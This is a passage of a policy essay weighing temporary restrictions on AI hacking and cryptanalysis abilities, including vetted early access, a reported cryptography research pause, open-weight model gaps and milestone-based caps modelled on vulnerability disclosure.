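| Moving to post-quantum encryption | Under way | Defender upgrade |
| Testing the new methods for weaknesses | Partly public; the pause may have slowed it | Defender upgrade |

The pause probably interferes with the last of these measures. Cryptographers learned that HAWK was weak while it was still a proposal, when the problem was far easier to fix than it would be after millions of devices depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because engineers are still choosing replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026).

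Once organisations have decided to replace RSA and elliptic curves, defenders can use a better attack on those methods mainly to judge how quickly they need to switch, while anyone who stole the attack could use it at once. Capping only research on these old methods would therefore hurt defenders less than pausing all AI cryptography. Separating that research from the rest would be hard in practice, because a mathematical technique that works on one method may help with another.

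The NSA's proposed first look raises another problem, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting American systems. If it learned of a weakness first, it could warn defenders sooner or keep the weakness for spying. Soghoian points out that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA's public warning is evidence that it will sometimes choose defence, at least when several companies already know the secret.

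The upgrade also comes too late for some data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years, some data will become readable too soon whenever

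$$x + y > z$$

Suppose attackers will need two years to break current encryption, and a pause would make it three. The pause would protect a slow organisation with short-lived secrets, such as a utility that needs two and a half years to switch to new encryption. It would not protect medical records that must stay secret for ten years, and a bank that protects one-day payment codes and can switch within six months would be safe without it. The pause helps only if it delays the attackers, and foreign laboratories have not agreed to it.

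### Where early access does least

That utility is typical of the organisations that early access helps least. The August letter singled out hospitals and water treatment plants as likely targets, and many of them have no staff who could use Mythos if Anthropic offered it. They depend on suppliers to send patches and on equipment that can accept them. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Rushed upgrades can also do damage. Soghoian fears one as large as the upgrade before the year 2000, but without the years of planning, and with important systems failing. Public money to replace equipment would help such organisations more than access to a stronger model.

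Biological defences take even longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns began that December. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to shorten this to 100 days. If cases in a new outbreak doubled every week, they would still grow by a factor of

$$2^{100/7} \approx 20{,}000$$

in that time. An AI model that designs a vaccine in an afternoon does not remove the need for trials and factories. Buterin's air filters are a better answer because they work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, but fitting them in enough buildings would take years. The case for restricting capability is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

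Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit the head start that any version of this approach can give defenders. If repairs take 12 months and a comparable open-weight model appears after seven, people are exposed for five months even if defenders start at once. Glasswing began in April, so a model seven months behind Mythos Preview would have appeared in November, when the ledger listed 217 fixes. The seven-month figure is an average for general ability, and the gap in hacking ability may be longer or shorter. Defenders can use open-weight models too, which helps organisations that the companies never vetted. But users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

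### How well the restrictions are likely to hold

Vetted access restricts everyone who is not on the list, so the conditions that helped earlier caps hold matter here too. The few companies that have the strongest models are a good chokepoint. Inspection is easier than it was for scanners or trucks, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can see each request. But substitutes arrive within months, and a user's identity is only a proxy for their intent. Independent researchers and small foreign companies may lose access to a tool they would have used for defence. Vetted access therefore looks weak as a permanent cap but reasonable for a few months, particularly if each new model goes to defenders first.

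The case for the reported cryptography pause is weaker. It also has a chokepoint, but foreign laboratories can readily do the same work, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company studies internally. The pause also holds back research on breaking ciphers, which defenders need. One of Reuters' sources said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that is right, a long pause could use up most of the American lead. The 1990s encryption limits had the same weakness, since they restricted a protective technology while foreign programmers kept working.

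### Caps that end when defenders are ready

A temporary cap works better if everyone knows what will end it. Anthropic's first report on Glasswing describes a small cap of this kind, the software industry's convention for disclosing newly discovered flaws. The finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch is available if the patch comes early. The patch is the defender milestone, and the 45 days give users time to install it. The 90-day limit prevents a slow supplier from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

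Governments and companies could apply the same design to AI. For example, a developer might limit a model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted users until maintainers had repaired 80% of the confirmed serious flaws the model had found in the thousand most widely used open-source projects. The limit would last nine months at most. The developer would have a commercial reason to pay for repairs, because faster repairs would let it sell the full model sooner. That would address the shortage of fixes, which early access alone does not.

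The milestone must be hard to manipulate. A developer that decides which flaws count as confirmed could reach 80% by confirming very few, so someone else should choose the sample. The milestone should also be based on what users have installed, since a fix in the main code may never be released.

Cryptography needs a longer schedule, because replacing a cipher takes much more work than patching a program. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, but they have more money and skill than most organisations. The share of banks, hospitals and websites that have switched would therefore be a better milestone than the two companies' progress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, could judge this with less conflict of interest than the NSA.

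There seems to be no public milestone for ending the reported pause. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. The details of an attack may need to stay secret, but the government could still state which defences must be in place before a restriction ends. Otherwise, organisations that have not been briefed do not know what they are supposed to finish, or by when.

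A cap should also lapse if anyone can download a model with the same ability, because it would then restrain mainly the people who obey it. In cybersecurity, the cap may therefore last only months, so the milestone has to be one maintainers can reach in that time. In biology, better ventilation and faster vaccine production would take years, and keeping a cap until they were ready would require every country whose developers could release an equivalent model to agree.
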